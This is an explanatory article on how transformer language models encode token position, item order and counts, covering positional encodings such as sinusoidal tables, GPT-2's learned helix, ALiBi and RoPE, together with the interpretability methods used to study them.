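# How language models represent position, order and counting internally

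## What position, order and count mean inside a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Almost all current models use the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017 and that underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of a text's meaning depends on word order. For example, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words but mean different things. Yet attention, the central operation of a transformer, compares words by their content and has no built-in way to tell which came first. Information about where a word stands, what preceded it and how often something has occurred has to enter the computation some other way. Designers can supply a signal for position, and training can produce internal representations of order and number that nobody specified. Interpretability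 researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, try to find these representations and establish what they do.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Take the unfinished sentence "The cat chased the". A program called a tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Here each word is one token, though a rarer word might take two or three. A table then gives each token a starting vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. From there on every token has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the network reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

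$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads running in parallel. A head multiplies each token's residual vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term and the keys like labels. To update the last "the", the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token it may attend to, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by another learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. One head might put most of its weight on "chased" and another on "cat".

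The second addition comes from the feed-forward layer, the MLP in the formula. It takes the vector of a single token, expands it into a larger set of units, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back. It uses the same weights at every token and moves no information between tokens. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the program picks "dog", it appends that token and runs the process again. Models that generate text this way also have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

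### Attention without a sense of order

Suppose the model has no mask, so every token can attend to every other, and no information about position. Its input is the three tokens "dog bites man". In one head, the query of "bites" scores 0.69 with "dog", 0 with itself and 0 with "man". The exponentials are 2, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the values were single numbers, say 4 for "dog", 0 for "bites" and 8 for "man", the head would output 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 = 4.

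With "man bites dog", only the order of the terms in this sum changes. Each query, key and value depends only on its own token, so the scores are the same and the output is again 4. The vector for "bites" is therefore identical in the two sentences, and by the same arithmetic so are the vectors for "dog" and "man". The feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so it can't introduce a difference. The next layer starts from the same three vectors, and the same reasoning applies to it and every later layer.

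Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021) express this as an equation in *Position Information in Transformers*. If $X$ holds the token vectors, $P$ reorders them and $T$ is the whole network, then $T(PX) = P\,T(X)$, so reordering the input only reorders the output. The network treats the sentence as an unordered collection, in which all that matters is which words it contains and how many times each appears. The model would make the same prediction at the final "man" in "dog bites man" as in "bites dog man".

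Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, concludes from a theorem that no transformer without a positional signal can solve a task in which order matters. The theorem is stated too broadly, because its proof requires every token to attend to every other one. A causal mask breaks this symmetry, as *Transformer Dissection* (2019) showed, so a text-generating model gets some information about order from the mask alone. Most models also receive a positional encoding, an added signal that marks each token's position.

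### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Absolute position is a token's place counted from the start of the input. Relative position is the distance in tokens between two tokens. Dufter and colleagues show the difference with the sentence "The cat chased the dog". Adding "Suddenly," to the front shifts the absolute position of every word but hardly affects the meaning, and "cat" and "dog" stay the same distance apart. Item index is an item's place in a list, however many tokens the items take up. A count is the number of things of a given kind that have occurred, regardless of their positions.

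The list "tea, milk, tea, salt" has a value for each. Treat every word and punctuation mark as one token and start counting at 1. The token "salt" then has absolute position 7, it stands two tokens after the last "tea", its item index is 4, and the list contains two teas. Small edits can change any one of these values and leave the other three alone:

| Text | Absolute position of "salt" | Tokens from last "tea" to "salt" | Item index of "salt" | Number of teas |
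|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea, milk, tea, salt | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Buy: tea, milk, tea, salt | **9** | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| tea, tea, milk, salt | 7 | **4** | 4 | 2 |
| Buy: tea, tea, salt | 7 | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| tea, tea, tea, salt | 7 | 2 | 4 | **3** |

A positional encoding that numbers tokens supplies only the first two columns. Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Position Encoding*, point out that a token may be a word, part of a word or a single character, and that a sentence may contain from ten to hundreds of tokens, so token position is a poor guide to the i-th word or sentence. Their alternative shows that position, index and count are all sums over tokens, which differ in which tokens are included. Each earlier token gets a gate value between 0 and 1, and the distance is the sum of these values. If every gate is 1, the sum is ordinary token distance. If the gates were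 1 only at commas and 0 elsewhere, it would measure distance in list items, and if they were 1 only at "tea", it would count occurrences of "tea".

Position, order and count are hard to tell apart in ordinary text. In a list of one-token items with a comma after each, the n-th item is always at position 2n − 1, so an internal signal that tracks one quantity also tracks the other. To show that a model represents item index rather than token position, an experiment has to vary the two independently.

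### How researchers look inside

The simplest tool is the linear probe. Researchers run the model on many texts, record the vector $h$ at some layer, and fit weights so that $Wh + b$ predicts a quantity, say the number of teas. They then test the probe on new texts. High accuracy shows that the layer holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Some of that accuracy can come from the probe's capacity to fit patterns, so Barez and colleagues recommend fitting a second probe to random labels as a baseline.

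Principal component analysis needs no labels. It finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so it can miss a quantity that accounts for little of the variation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, applied it to texts that list the contents of seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and so on) and end with a question about what one box contains. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, the vectors for the box labels were ordered by item index along one component. To separate index from token position, they added filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which moves every box to a later position without changing its index. The component correlated strongly with index and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

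Sparse dictionary methods split a vector into a few directions from a large learned set. The usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary $D$ such that $h \approx Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $z$. Researchers label a direction, or feature, by looking at the texts on which its entry in $z$ is active. The method can find features that nobody thought to look for. Barez and colleagues report that methods that use labelled data often do better when the quantity of interest is known in advance.

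The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the vector at a middle layer, which shows what the model would answer if the computation stopped there. But middle layers may organise information differently from the last one, so an answer that doesn't appear at layer 6 may still be present there in a form the output matrix doesn't pick up.

All four methods only read representations. To learn what a representation does, researchers change it and watch the output, which is called a causal intervention. In one kind, ablation, they set a head's output to zero or to its average, or delete one direction from the residual stream, and measure how much worse the model gets. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation to check probes. They fitted probes for properties such as part of speech in the language model BERT, erased the information that the probes had picked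 up, and tested the model's word predictions again. How well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the predictions depended on it. If ablation has no effect, the model may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Erasure can also damage neighbouring information, so a drop in performance is not conclusive evidence that the model used what was erased.

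Activation patching replaces a vector instead of deleting it. One could run a model on a list with two teas and on a list with three, copy a vector from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer changes from two to three. Copying a whole vector transfers everything in it, so a narrower edit along one direction gives more specific evidence. Dai and colleagues made such an edit by shifting the vector for the first box along their component. In one example, one step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", the second item, and two steps changed it to "map", the third. Their control over the answer was imperfect, since three steps still gave "map" and four skipped "coat" and gave "string".

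Adding filler at the front of a text doesn't change the distances between boxes, so it cannot alone rule out relative position as the explanation. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports a test that can. It uses facts of unequal length, so that order of mention and token distance pick out different facts. Editing a vector for order led the models to select the fact with the matching order more often than the fact at the matching distance, by 72.1 percentage points in a Qwen model, 58.9 in Gemma and 28.4 in Llama. The representation of order in these models is evidently not just a measure of distance, although the evidence is much weaker for Llama.

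### Decodable, used and reported

These methods support claims of different strength. A quantity is *decodable* if a probe or similar method can recover it from the activations. The model *uses* the quantity if changing the quantity's representation changes the output as predicted. The model *reports* the quantity if it gives the right value when asked. For instance, a model might break lines at the correct width but give the wrong number when asked for that width.

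Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give a simple example of a count that is decodable but not used. Their model was a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens and takes its answer from one extra summary token. They trained it to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, and it learned to do this without error. In the final layers, a linear probe on a patch that contained a shape could recover the total with more than 90% accuracy. But when they copied that patch's vector from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one, the model still answered "one".

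This is probably because attention had by then stopped carrying information from the patches to the summary token. That is certainly true after the last attention step, since no later step can move information between them. In the middle layers, by contrast, probes on the same patches recovered the total poorly, but copying a patch from the two-shape image flipped the answer to "two". A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that a representation is unused. The model was small and the images artificial, but the same reasoning applies to text.

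A similar gap appears in a language model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse autoencoder features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped the output in up to 27% of cases. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6% of cases, and ablating random features flipped it in 1%.

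A model can give wrong answers even when a probe decodes the right ones almost every time. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer to yes-or-no questions about cause and effect with an accuracy of about 0.97, while the model's own answers were right about half the time. Researchers have found the same kind of gap with counts. Such a gap doesn't establish that the model had the answer and failed to output it, as Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) show with a toy example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*.

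In a simple example, the correct answer is 0 or 1, equally often, and the model's last internal state equals that answer. The output score for "0" is always 0, and the score for "1" is the correct answer minus 2, so it is either −2 or −1. The model picks the answer with the higher score, so it always answers "0". It is wrong whenever the correct answer is 1, and a probe on the internal state is right in every one of those cases. But the score for "1" also identifies the correct answer, since −2 means 0 and −1 means 1. The information is therefore still present in the output scores and is lost only when the model picks the highest one.

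Ravulapalli and Chadha then looked for a real loss in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on a task where it had to recall which of six assignments belonged to a given name. They fitted one decoder to the final internal state and another to the output scores. On the 193 test questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the decoder for the internal state had no detectable advantage. The test was weak because there were only 20 training examples per possible answer, and it could have missed a small loss.

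## Absolute position: fixed sine waves and learned tables

The most direct way to give a transformer word order is to add a position vector to each token's starting vector before the first layer. The input at position $i$ is then

$$x_i = e_i + p_i$$

where $e_i$ depends only on the token and $p_i$ only on the position. The word "dog" now has a different vector at position 1 than at position 3, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" no longer look alike to the network. Designers of early transformers either computed $p_i$ from a formula or let training choose it.

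### The sinusoidal formula

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, computed the vectors from sines and cosines. The $d$ entries of the vector form pairs. At position $p$, pair number $i$ (counting from 0) is

$$\big(\sin(\omega_i p),\ \cos(\omega_i p)\big), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{1}{10000^{2i/d}}$$

Each pair behaves like a clock hand that turns by $\omega_i$ radians per token. The standard model had 512 entries and therefore 256 hands. The fastest takes about 6.3 tokens for a full turn and the slowest nearly 63,000. A vector with four entries has just two hands, which turn by 1 and by 0.01 radians per token:

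| Position | Fast pair | Slow pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.841, 0.540) | (0.010, 1.000) |
| 2 | (0.909, −0.416) | (0.020, 1.000) |
| 3 | (0.141, −0.990) | (0.030, 1.000) |
| 44 | (0.018, 1.000) | (0.426, 0.905) |

The fast pair separates neighbouring tokens, but by position 44 it has made almost exactly seven turns, so its values are nearly the same as at position 0. The slow pair's values distinguish the two positions. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) compares this to binary numbers, in which the lowest digit flips at every step and the higher ones change less often.

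Moving forward by $k$ tokens turns each hand by the angle $\omega k$, wherever it was before. The angle-sum identities show this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\sin \omega(p+k)\\ \cos \omega(p+k)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos \omega k & \sin \omega k\\ -\sin \omega k & \cos \omega k\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\sin \omega p\\ \cos \omega p\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix depends on $k$ but not on $p$. For the fast pair and $k = 1$, its entries are 0.540 and ±0.841. Applying it to the values at position 2 gives a sine of 0.909 × 0.540 − 0.416 × 0.841 = 0.141, which is the sine at position 3. The same matrix maps the values at position 500 to those at position 501.

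This is useful because attention compares vectors by dot product. For two hands of the same speed at positions $p$ and $q$, the dot product is $\cos \omega(p-q)$, which depends only on their distance. If a head's query weights turn every hand back by one token, the score becomes a sum of terms $\cos \omega(p-1-q)$ and is highest at $q = p-1$, the previous token. A fast hand alone would give almost as high a score about six tokens further back, but the slower hands would lower the total there. The same weights could therefore find the previous token anywhere in the text. Vaswani and colleagues only hypothesised that models would learn to attend by relative position in this way.

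They also tried learning the vectors in training, and translation quality hardly changed. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, was 25.7 with learned vectors and 25.8 with sine waves. They preferred the formula because it might let the model handle texts longer than those in training. The formula gives a vector for any position, but the layers that read the vectors weren't trained on those for positions beyond the training length. In later translation tests, models that encoded relative distances did much better than models with absolute positions on sentences longer than any seen in training.

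### One trained vector per position

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses a learned table. In the smallest version of the model, the table has 1,024 rows of 768 numbers, one row for each position. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them along with the model's other weights.

A learned table with 1,024 rows has no row for a 1,025th token. An engineer could add one, but its numbers would be arbitrary, because no formula connects it to the row before. The review *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) notes that a learned table places no structural constraint on the difference between adjacent positions. Any similarity between neighbouring rows comes from training.

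The last row of GPT-2's table illustrates the problem. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) calculated from the weights how strongly the rows near the end of the table attend to earlier rows in one first-layer head. With positions numbered from 0, the curves for positions 1,019 to 1,022 largely overlap, while the curve for position 1,023 is flat and close to zero. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that this row got too little training, and training the other rows did not make up for it. The causal mask stops any other token from attending to the last one, so its row could only help to predict a 1,025th token, and the training texts never contained one.

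### The helix in GPT-2's table

Most of GPT-2's table follows a smooth curve, although nothing required it to. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) applied principal component analysis to the rows and found that three of the 768 dimensions account for 90% of their variance in the smallest model. Plotted in those three dimensions, the rows form a helix, with position 1 near one end and position 1,022 near the other. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia examined, all but the largest (GPT-2 XL), had a clear helix. Stanford researchers had trained five of those eight separately.

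The ends of the table are irregular. Yedidia left out position 0, which is always an outlier, and could not explain why position 1,023 was also an outlier. Kamoda and colleagues suspect a lack of training, which would explain the outlier at 1,023. In OpenAI's models, the first hundred or so rows are spread further apart and partly use other dimensions. Removing them makes the rest of the helix much cleaner.

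The position vectors also interfere little with the words. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, measured the cosine similarity between them and the token embeddings, the starting vectors for tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The highest value was 0.15, for a pair that included a "glitch token", an oddity of the vocabulary. The position table's main directions are concentrated in about 40 of the 768 entries, and the token embeddings make little use of those entries. Adding the two vectors is therefore almost like storing word and position in separate slots.

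Gibson also found that the length, or norm, of the position vectors varies only moderately after the first hundred positions, and suggested why this might help. Before each attention step, GPT-2 rescales every token's vector to a standard size, an operation known as LayerNorm. If word and position are at right angles, the total length before rescaling is

$$|e + p| \approx \sqrt{|e|^2 + |p|^2}$$

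Stable position-vector norms keep the strength of a word's signal consistent across positions. Suppose a word's vector has length 3 and every position vector is perpendicular to it and has length 4. Their sum always has length 5, so after division by 5 the word's share is 0.6 everywhere. If one position vector had length 8, the word's share there would fall to about 0.35, and later layers would receive a weaker signal for the same word.

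### Why the table might curve

Readers of Yedidia's post suggested two reasons why training produced a helix instead of the single entry counting 0, 1, 2 and so on that a human designer might have used. The first is that a straight line takes too much room. If 1,024 points were spaced a fair distance apart on a line, they would reach far from the origin, and LayerNorm would remove much of the difference in length that distinguishes them. If the points have to stay near the surface of a sphere, a long curve has to bend. The second reason is that a helix makes "look back N tokens" the same operation at every position, because rotating the helix about its axis and sliding it along that axis maps the curve onto itself. A shift in the sinusoidal formula is also a rotation.

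As another reader pointed out, a straight line also maps onto itself when it slides along its own length, so the second reason can't explain the curve without the first. Yedidia considered the helix unexplained, and both reasons are conjectures that fit it but were proposed after it was observed.

Other models with learned tables make the puzzle harder. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, measured how the similarity between two rows changes with the distance between them. In GPT-2 it rises and falls periodically. Among Meta's OPT models, the one with 350 million parameters shows a similar pattern, but the smallest and the larger ones don't. In Galactica, a family trained on academic papers, the similarity rises and falls in the smaller models but mostly declines in the largest. It also rises and falls in CodeParrot, which has GPT-2's architecture but was trained on Python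 code, though the curve has a different shape.

Luo and Love also examined GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience articles. In these models, similarity falls weakly over the first 450 tokens, dips below zero, then returns to zero. All these models face much the same pressure from rescaling and benefit from looking back a fixed distance, so those two reasons can't be the whole explanation. Model size and training data evidently matter too.

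*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) compares learned position vectors with those from the 2017 formula and finds that the learned ones occupy fewer dimensions and contain more slow waves.

### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

Kamoda and colleagues worked out from the weights how GPT-2's first layer uses its table of position vectors. They split each attention score into terms for the words, for the positions and for combinations of the two. One position term depends only on the attended token's position and rises steadily with it. The causal mask hides everything after the current token, so this term is highest for the nearest visible tokens. A second term compares the two tokens' position vectors. It oscillates with distance but also favours nearby tokens, and the oscillation almost disappears after softmax. On real text, one head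 attended to the nearest tokens, as the calculation predicted. In another head, the word terms were larger and attention went mostly to copies of the current word.

Some heads in later layers attend specifically to the previous token, which is more precise than favouring nearby tokens. These previous-token heads help the model copy text. If "ninja turtle" occurred earlier and the text now reads "ninja", an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "ninja". It can do this only if an earlier head has already stored, at the position of "turtle", that the preceding word was "ninja".

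GPT-2 small can still find the previous token when neighbouring rows of its position table are identical. A 2023 experiment replaced each group of neighbouring rows with their average, so with groups of ten, for example, ten tokens in a row received the same position vector. The output hardly changed for groups of 5, 10 or 20, and performance began to break down only at around 50 or 100. On a prompt that required the model to repeat a phrase starting with "orange apple", it still gave "orange" more than 99% probability as the next word. The main previous-token heads also kept their attention patterns, so they must have been getting the exact order from somewhere else.

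The position information comes from the causal mask and from what earlier layers write into the residual stream. Some early heads spread their attention roughly evenly over all preceding tokens. Because each token has one more predecessor than the token before it, these heads leave a signal that changes with position. To isolate the signal, the experiment used a prompt with one word repeated 1,024 times, so any difference between the tokens had to come from position. By layer 2, the signal forms its own helix, in nearly the same dimensions as the table but with a different shape.

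The early previous-token heads combine this signal with a reduced score for the current token. Suppose the current token is at position 10 and each nearby token's score equals its position. Position 11 would score highest, but the mask hides it. The head also subtracts 3 from the score of any token that matches the current one, so position 10 drops from 10 to 7. The previous token now has the highest score, 9. With scores of 7, 8, 9 and 7 for the last four tokens, softmax gives the previous one about 61% of the weight. Two of the real heads, L2H2 and L3H3 (layer 2, head 2 and layer 3, head 3, counting from 0), give the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens together.

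This mechanism should fail when a word occurs twice in a row, because the penalty then also applies to the previous token. In the example, position 9's score would drop to 6, and position 8 would have the highest score. GPT-2's previous-token heads do have trouble with repeated words.

Head L4H11 is far more precise, giving the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. Its scores peak at that token instead of dipping at the current one. It seems to gather signals from at least six earlier heads. Averaging the position signal in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damaged that head's attention pattern, but the same change just before L4H11 had little effect. Stopping every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupted L4H11, even though the position table was unchanged.

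A final intervention tested how L4H11 affects GPT-2's prediction. It redirected the head's attention so that "pirate" instead of "turtle" would appear to follow "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The prediction changed from "turtle" at 99% to "pirate" at 65%. Without the doubling, the prediction changed little, probably because later layers also read the previous token from the earlier heads.

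### Having a table and using it

The table gives every position its own vector, so exact position is decodable before the first layer. The averaging test shows that GPT-2 can copy text without those exact distinctions, but the model may still use the table for approximate position. Neighbouring rows lie close together on the helix, so averaging ten of them preserves roughly where a token is. The damage from averaging larger groups suggests that the model needs at least this approximate information. Two heads in layer 0 changed noticeably even with small groups.

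GPT-2 often directs a large share of attention to the first token, at position 0, whatever the word is. This pattern is called an attention sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel used weight analysis and causal interventions to trace the sink partly to how the first feed-forward layer transforms the position vector.

Some models also depend on absolute position where they shouldn't. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) gave models the same sentences but numbered the words from, for example, 101 instead of 1. This changed neither the meaning nor the distances between words, but GPT-2, OPT and BART became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Only RoBERTa performed about as well as before. For more than 70% of the sentences, GPT-2 predicted the words best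 with no shift. OPT-350M, whose table has ripples like GPT-2's, coped better than a GPT-2 of similar size, so the shape of a table is a poor guide to how well a model tolerates shifts.

These findings are about an old design. Luo and Love note that newer families such as LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek have no position table and use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to position. RoPE keeps the rotation from the 2017 formula but uses it to compute attention scores, without adding anything to the token's vector. These models still have the causal mask, which GPT-2 relied on to find the previous token.

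## Relative position: rotating queries and keys

GPT-2 adds position to the residual stream once, before the first layer, and its attention heads have to derive distances from that. A relative encoding instead puts the distance between two tokens directly into their attention score, in every layer. It can do this by subtracting a penalty that grows with distance or, as RoPE does, by rotating the queries and keys.

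### A penalty for distance

ALiBi, short for Attention with Linear Biases, is the simpler method. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, take the usual dot product of query and key and subtract a multiple of the distance:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = q_i \cdot k_j - m\,(i-j)$$

Each head has its own slope $m$, fixed before training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Suppose a key 11 tokens back matches the query 3 points better than the key 1 token back. In the head with slope 1/2, the distant key loses 5 points more than the near one, so the near key scores higher. In the head with slope 1/256, the distant key loses only 0.04 points more, so it still scores higher because it matches the query better.

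Press and colleagues wanted models that train on short texts and still work on long ones. They trained models on 512-token stretches of Wikipedia and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. With the sine waves of 2017, perplexity improved for only 20 tokens beyond the training length and got worse after about 50. With RoPE, it improved for about 200 extra tokens. A learned bias for each distance, as in Google's T5 model, extended the improvement to 600 tokens but at least doubled the training time. ALiBi models did best at around twice their training length and still performed well at 10,000 tokens. But models can often predict the next token from nearby text, so good perplexity at 10,000 tokens doesn't establish that a model can find a fact that far back.

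### The rotary score

Su, Lu and colleagues proposed RoPE in *RoFormer* (2021). It spread quickly, partly because the research group EleutherAI tested it in many setups and reported in *Rotary Embeddings* that it matched or beat every other available method.

RoPE splits the $d$ entries of a head's query into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and does the same with the key. At position $p$ it turns pair number $i$ by the angle $\omega_i p$, where $\omega_i = b^{-2i/d}$. The base $b$ was originally 10,000, which gives the same range of speeds as the sinusoidal formula. Write $R(\alpha)$ for a rotation by $\alpha$. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, one pair contributes

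$$\big(R(\omega m)\,q\big)^{\!\top} \big(R(\omega n)\,k\big) = q^\top R(\omega m)^\top R(\omega n)\,k = q^\top R\big(\omega(n-m)\big)\,k$$

The second step works because transposing a rotation reverses it, so only the difference between the two turns remains. If $\varphi_i$ is the angle from query to key before any rotation and $r = m-n$ is the distance, the whole score (before the usual division) is

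$$\text{score} = \sum_i |q_i|\,|k_i| \cos(\varphi_i - \omega_i r)$$

The token vectors determine the lengths and the angles $\varphi_i$. Explicit position enters only through $r$.

Suppose a head has one fast pair of coordinates, which rotates by 1 radian per token, and one slow pair, which rotates by 0.01 radians per token. Before rotation, both pairs are (1, 0) in the query and in the key. The table shows the query at position 7 and the key at position 5, then both shifted by 100 positions.

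| | Query at 7, key at 5 | Query at 107, key at 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pair, query | (0.754, 0.657) | (0.983, 0.185) |
| Fast pair, key | (0.284, −0.959) | (−0.241, −0.971) |
| Slow pair, query | (0.998, 0.070) | (0.480, 0.877) |
| Slow pair, key | (0.999, 0.050) | (0.498, 0.867) |
| Fast dot product | −0.416 | −0.416 |
| Slow dot product | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **Score** | **0.584** | **0.584** |

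All four arrows have moved, but the score is the same because both dot products depend only on the distance of 2.

There are few alternatives to rotation. An analysis on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street starts from three requirements: the encoding multiplies queries and keys by a matrix, only relative position matters, and the effect changes continuously with distance. Shifting by $s$ and then by $t$ must equal shifting by $s+t$, so the matrix must have the form $e^{tM}$ for some fixed $M$. The practical options are to leave the vectors alone, shrink them exponentially with distance, rotate them, or combine shrinking with rotation. Another, odder family produces terms that grow in proportion to distance, and ALiBi belongs to it if the queries and keys get extra entries.

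### Does attention fade with distance?

ALiBi favours nearby tokens by design. Su and colleagues listed a similar property among RoPE's advantages: the dependency between tokens decays as the distance between them grows. *GeoPE* (2025), which extends RoPE to grids such as images, still treats this decay as crucial and aims to preserve it.

The original argument, which *ID-Align* (2025) recounts, relied on the fact that an upper bound on the score falls with distance, and on a plot for a query and key whose entries are all 1. But the score can rise while its upper bound falls. The plot also covers only a special case, because identical vectors are perfectly aligned at distance 0 and rotation can only make the match worse. If the vectors start out pointing in opposite directions, rotation improves the match.

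In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved two results against the decay claim. First, for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest score at exactly that distance. For example, setting $\varphi_i = 50\,\omega_i$ in every pair makes all the cosines equal 1 for the token 50 places back and nowhere else. Second, if queries and keys are independent random vectors from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance, because rotating a random vector with no preferred direction doesn't give it one.

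RoPE weakens content matches over long distances, even though it doesn't favour near tokens in general. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) compares a key that resembles the query with an unrelated one. The similar key's average advantage is proportional to $\sum_i \cos(\omega_i r)$, which tends to fall with distance and can drop below zero if the base is very small. This is compatible with the random-vector result, because unrelated vectors have no alignment to lose. The calculation weights every pair of dimensions equally, but a trained model can avoid much of the loss by relying on its slowly rotating pairs.

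### Fast and slow pairs in Gemma 7B

Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, relies on its slowest-rotating pairs. Barbero and colleagues ran it on ten Shakespeare quotes and measured the average length of each of the 128 pairs in its queries and keys. A pair's query length times its key length is the most it can add to an attention score. In every layer, the slowest pairs had by far the greatest lengths. Value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation is probably the cause. Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, also relies more on its slow pairs.

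A few heads use the fast pairs instead. In Gemma's first layer, head 8 attends to the previous token and head 5 to the current token, whatever the words are. Barbero and colleagues call head 5's pattern diagonal. They don't know why the model learned it and suggest it may be a training "bug".

The previous-token head closely resembles a construction from their proofs that turns every key pair one step ahead of the query pair. In the two-pair example, the score becomes $\cos(r-1) + \cos(0.01(r-1))$, which is 2 for the previous token and 1.54 for the current token and the one two places back. Vectors with larger magnitudes multiply these gaps, and softmax can then put nearly all the weight on the previous token. Two pairs aren't quite enough, because the fast pair has almost completed a turn at the token seven places back, which therefore scores 1.96. Adding pairs with speeds in between lowers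 that score.

GPT-2 needs several heads and layers to find the previous token precisely, and its method has trouble with repeated words. A single rotary head can do this even when a word repeats, because the keys for the two copies are rotated by different angles. Without a positional encoding, a first-layer head would give both copies the same score, so neither could get more than half the attention weight.

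Some heads combine fast and slow pairs. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues think fast pairs detect the adjacent apostrophe and a slow band produces the default attention to the start marker. Their evidence comes mostly from measured lengths and attention patterns. They did not change individual pairs in the trained model and measure the effect on its output.

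### Drift in the slow pairs, and p-RoPE

Slow pairs suit content because their angles hardly change over short distances, but they do change over long ones. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair turns by about one radian in 10,000 tokens, which reduces the contribution of a perfect match from 1 to 0.54. After some 31,000 tokens it has made half a turn, and the same match contributes −1, lowering the key's score.

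Barbero and colleagues proved that a head with a single rotating pair can't attend reliably to a chosen token in an arbitrarily long text, because some reordering of the tokens will make another one score higher. Real heads have many pairs, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly, though the slow bands in Gemma often centre on one frequency. Barbero's team thinks drift also explains why Llama 3's designers raised the base to 500,000. With that base, the slowest pair turns by only about a quarter of a radian over the model's 128,000-token context, compared with two full turns for a base of 10,000.

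Their own remedy, p-RoPE, stops the slowest pairs from rotating at all. The number $p$ is the fraction that still rotates, so $p = 1$ is ordinary RoPE and $p = 0$ is NoPE, attention with no positional encoding. A pair that doesn't rotate contributes the same amount at every distance. Barbero and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with each variant, using 8,000-token contexts, and obtained these perplexities:

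| Encoding | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| p-RoPE, p = 0.75 | **4.441** | **6.442** |
| p-RoPE, p = 0.25 | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest quarter stopped instead | 4.459 | 6.468 |

The gain from stopping the slowest quarter of the rotations was tiny, especially on FlanV2. On the Wiki data, stopping the fastest quarter also did slightly better than ordinary RoPE, which the theory doesn't predict. A context of 8,000 tokens is too short for much drift, so the experiment didn't test p-RoPE at the longer lengths where it should help most.

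### Positional and symbolic heads

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, give a definition of a positional head, which inspecting pair lengths doesn't provide. Their definition depends on how a head's scores change when the tokens before the current one are shuffled. The head is positional if each position keeps its score regardless of which token is now there, and symbolic if the scores move with the tokens. They prove that a head can be both only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same score and so attends to them evenly.

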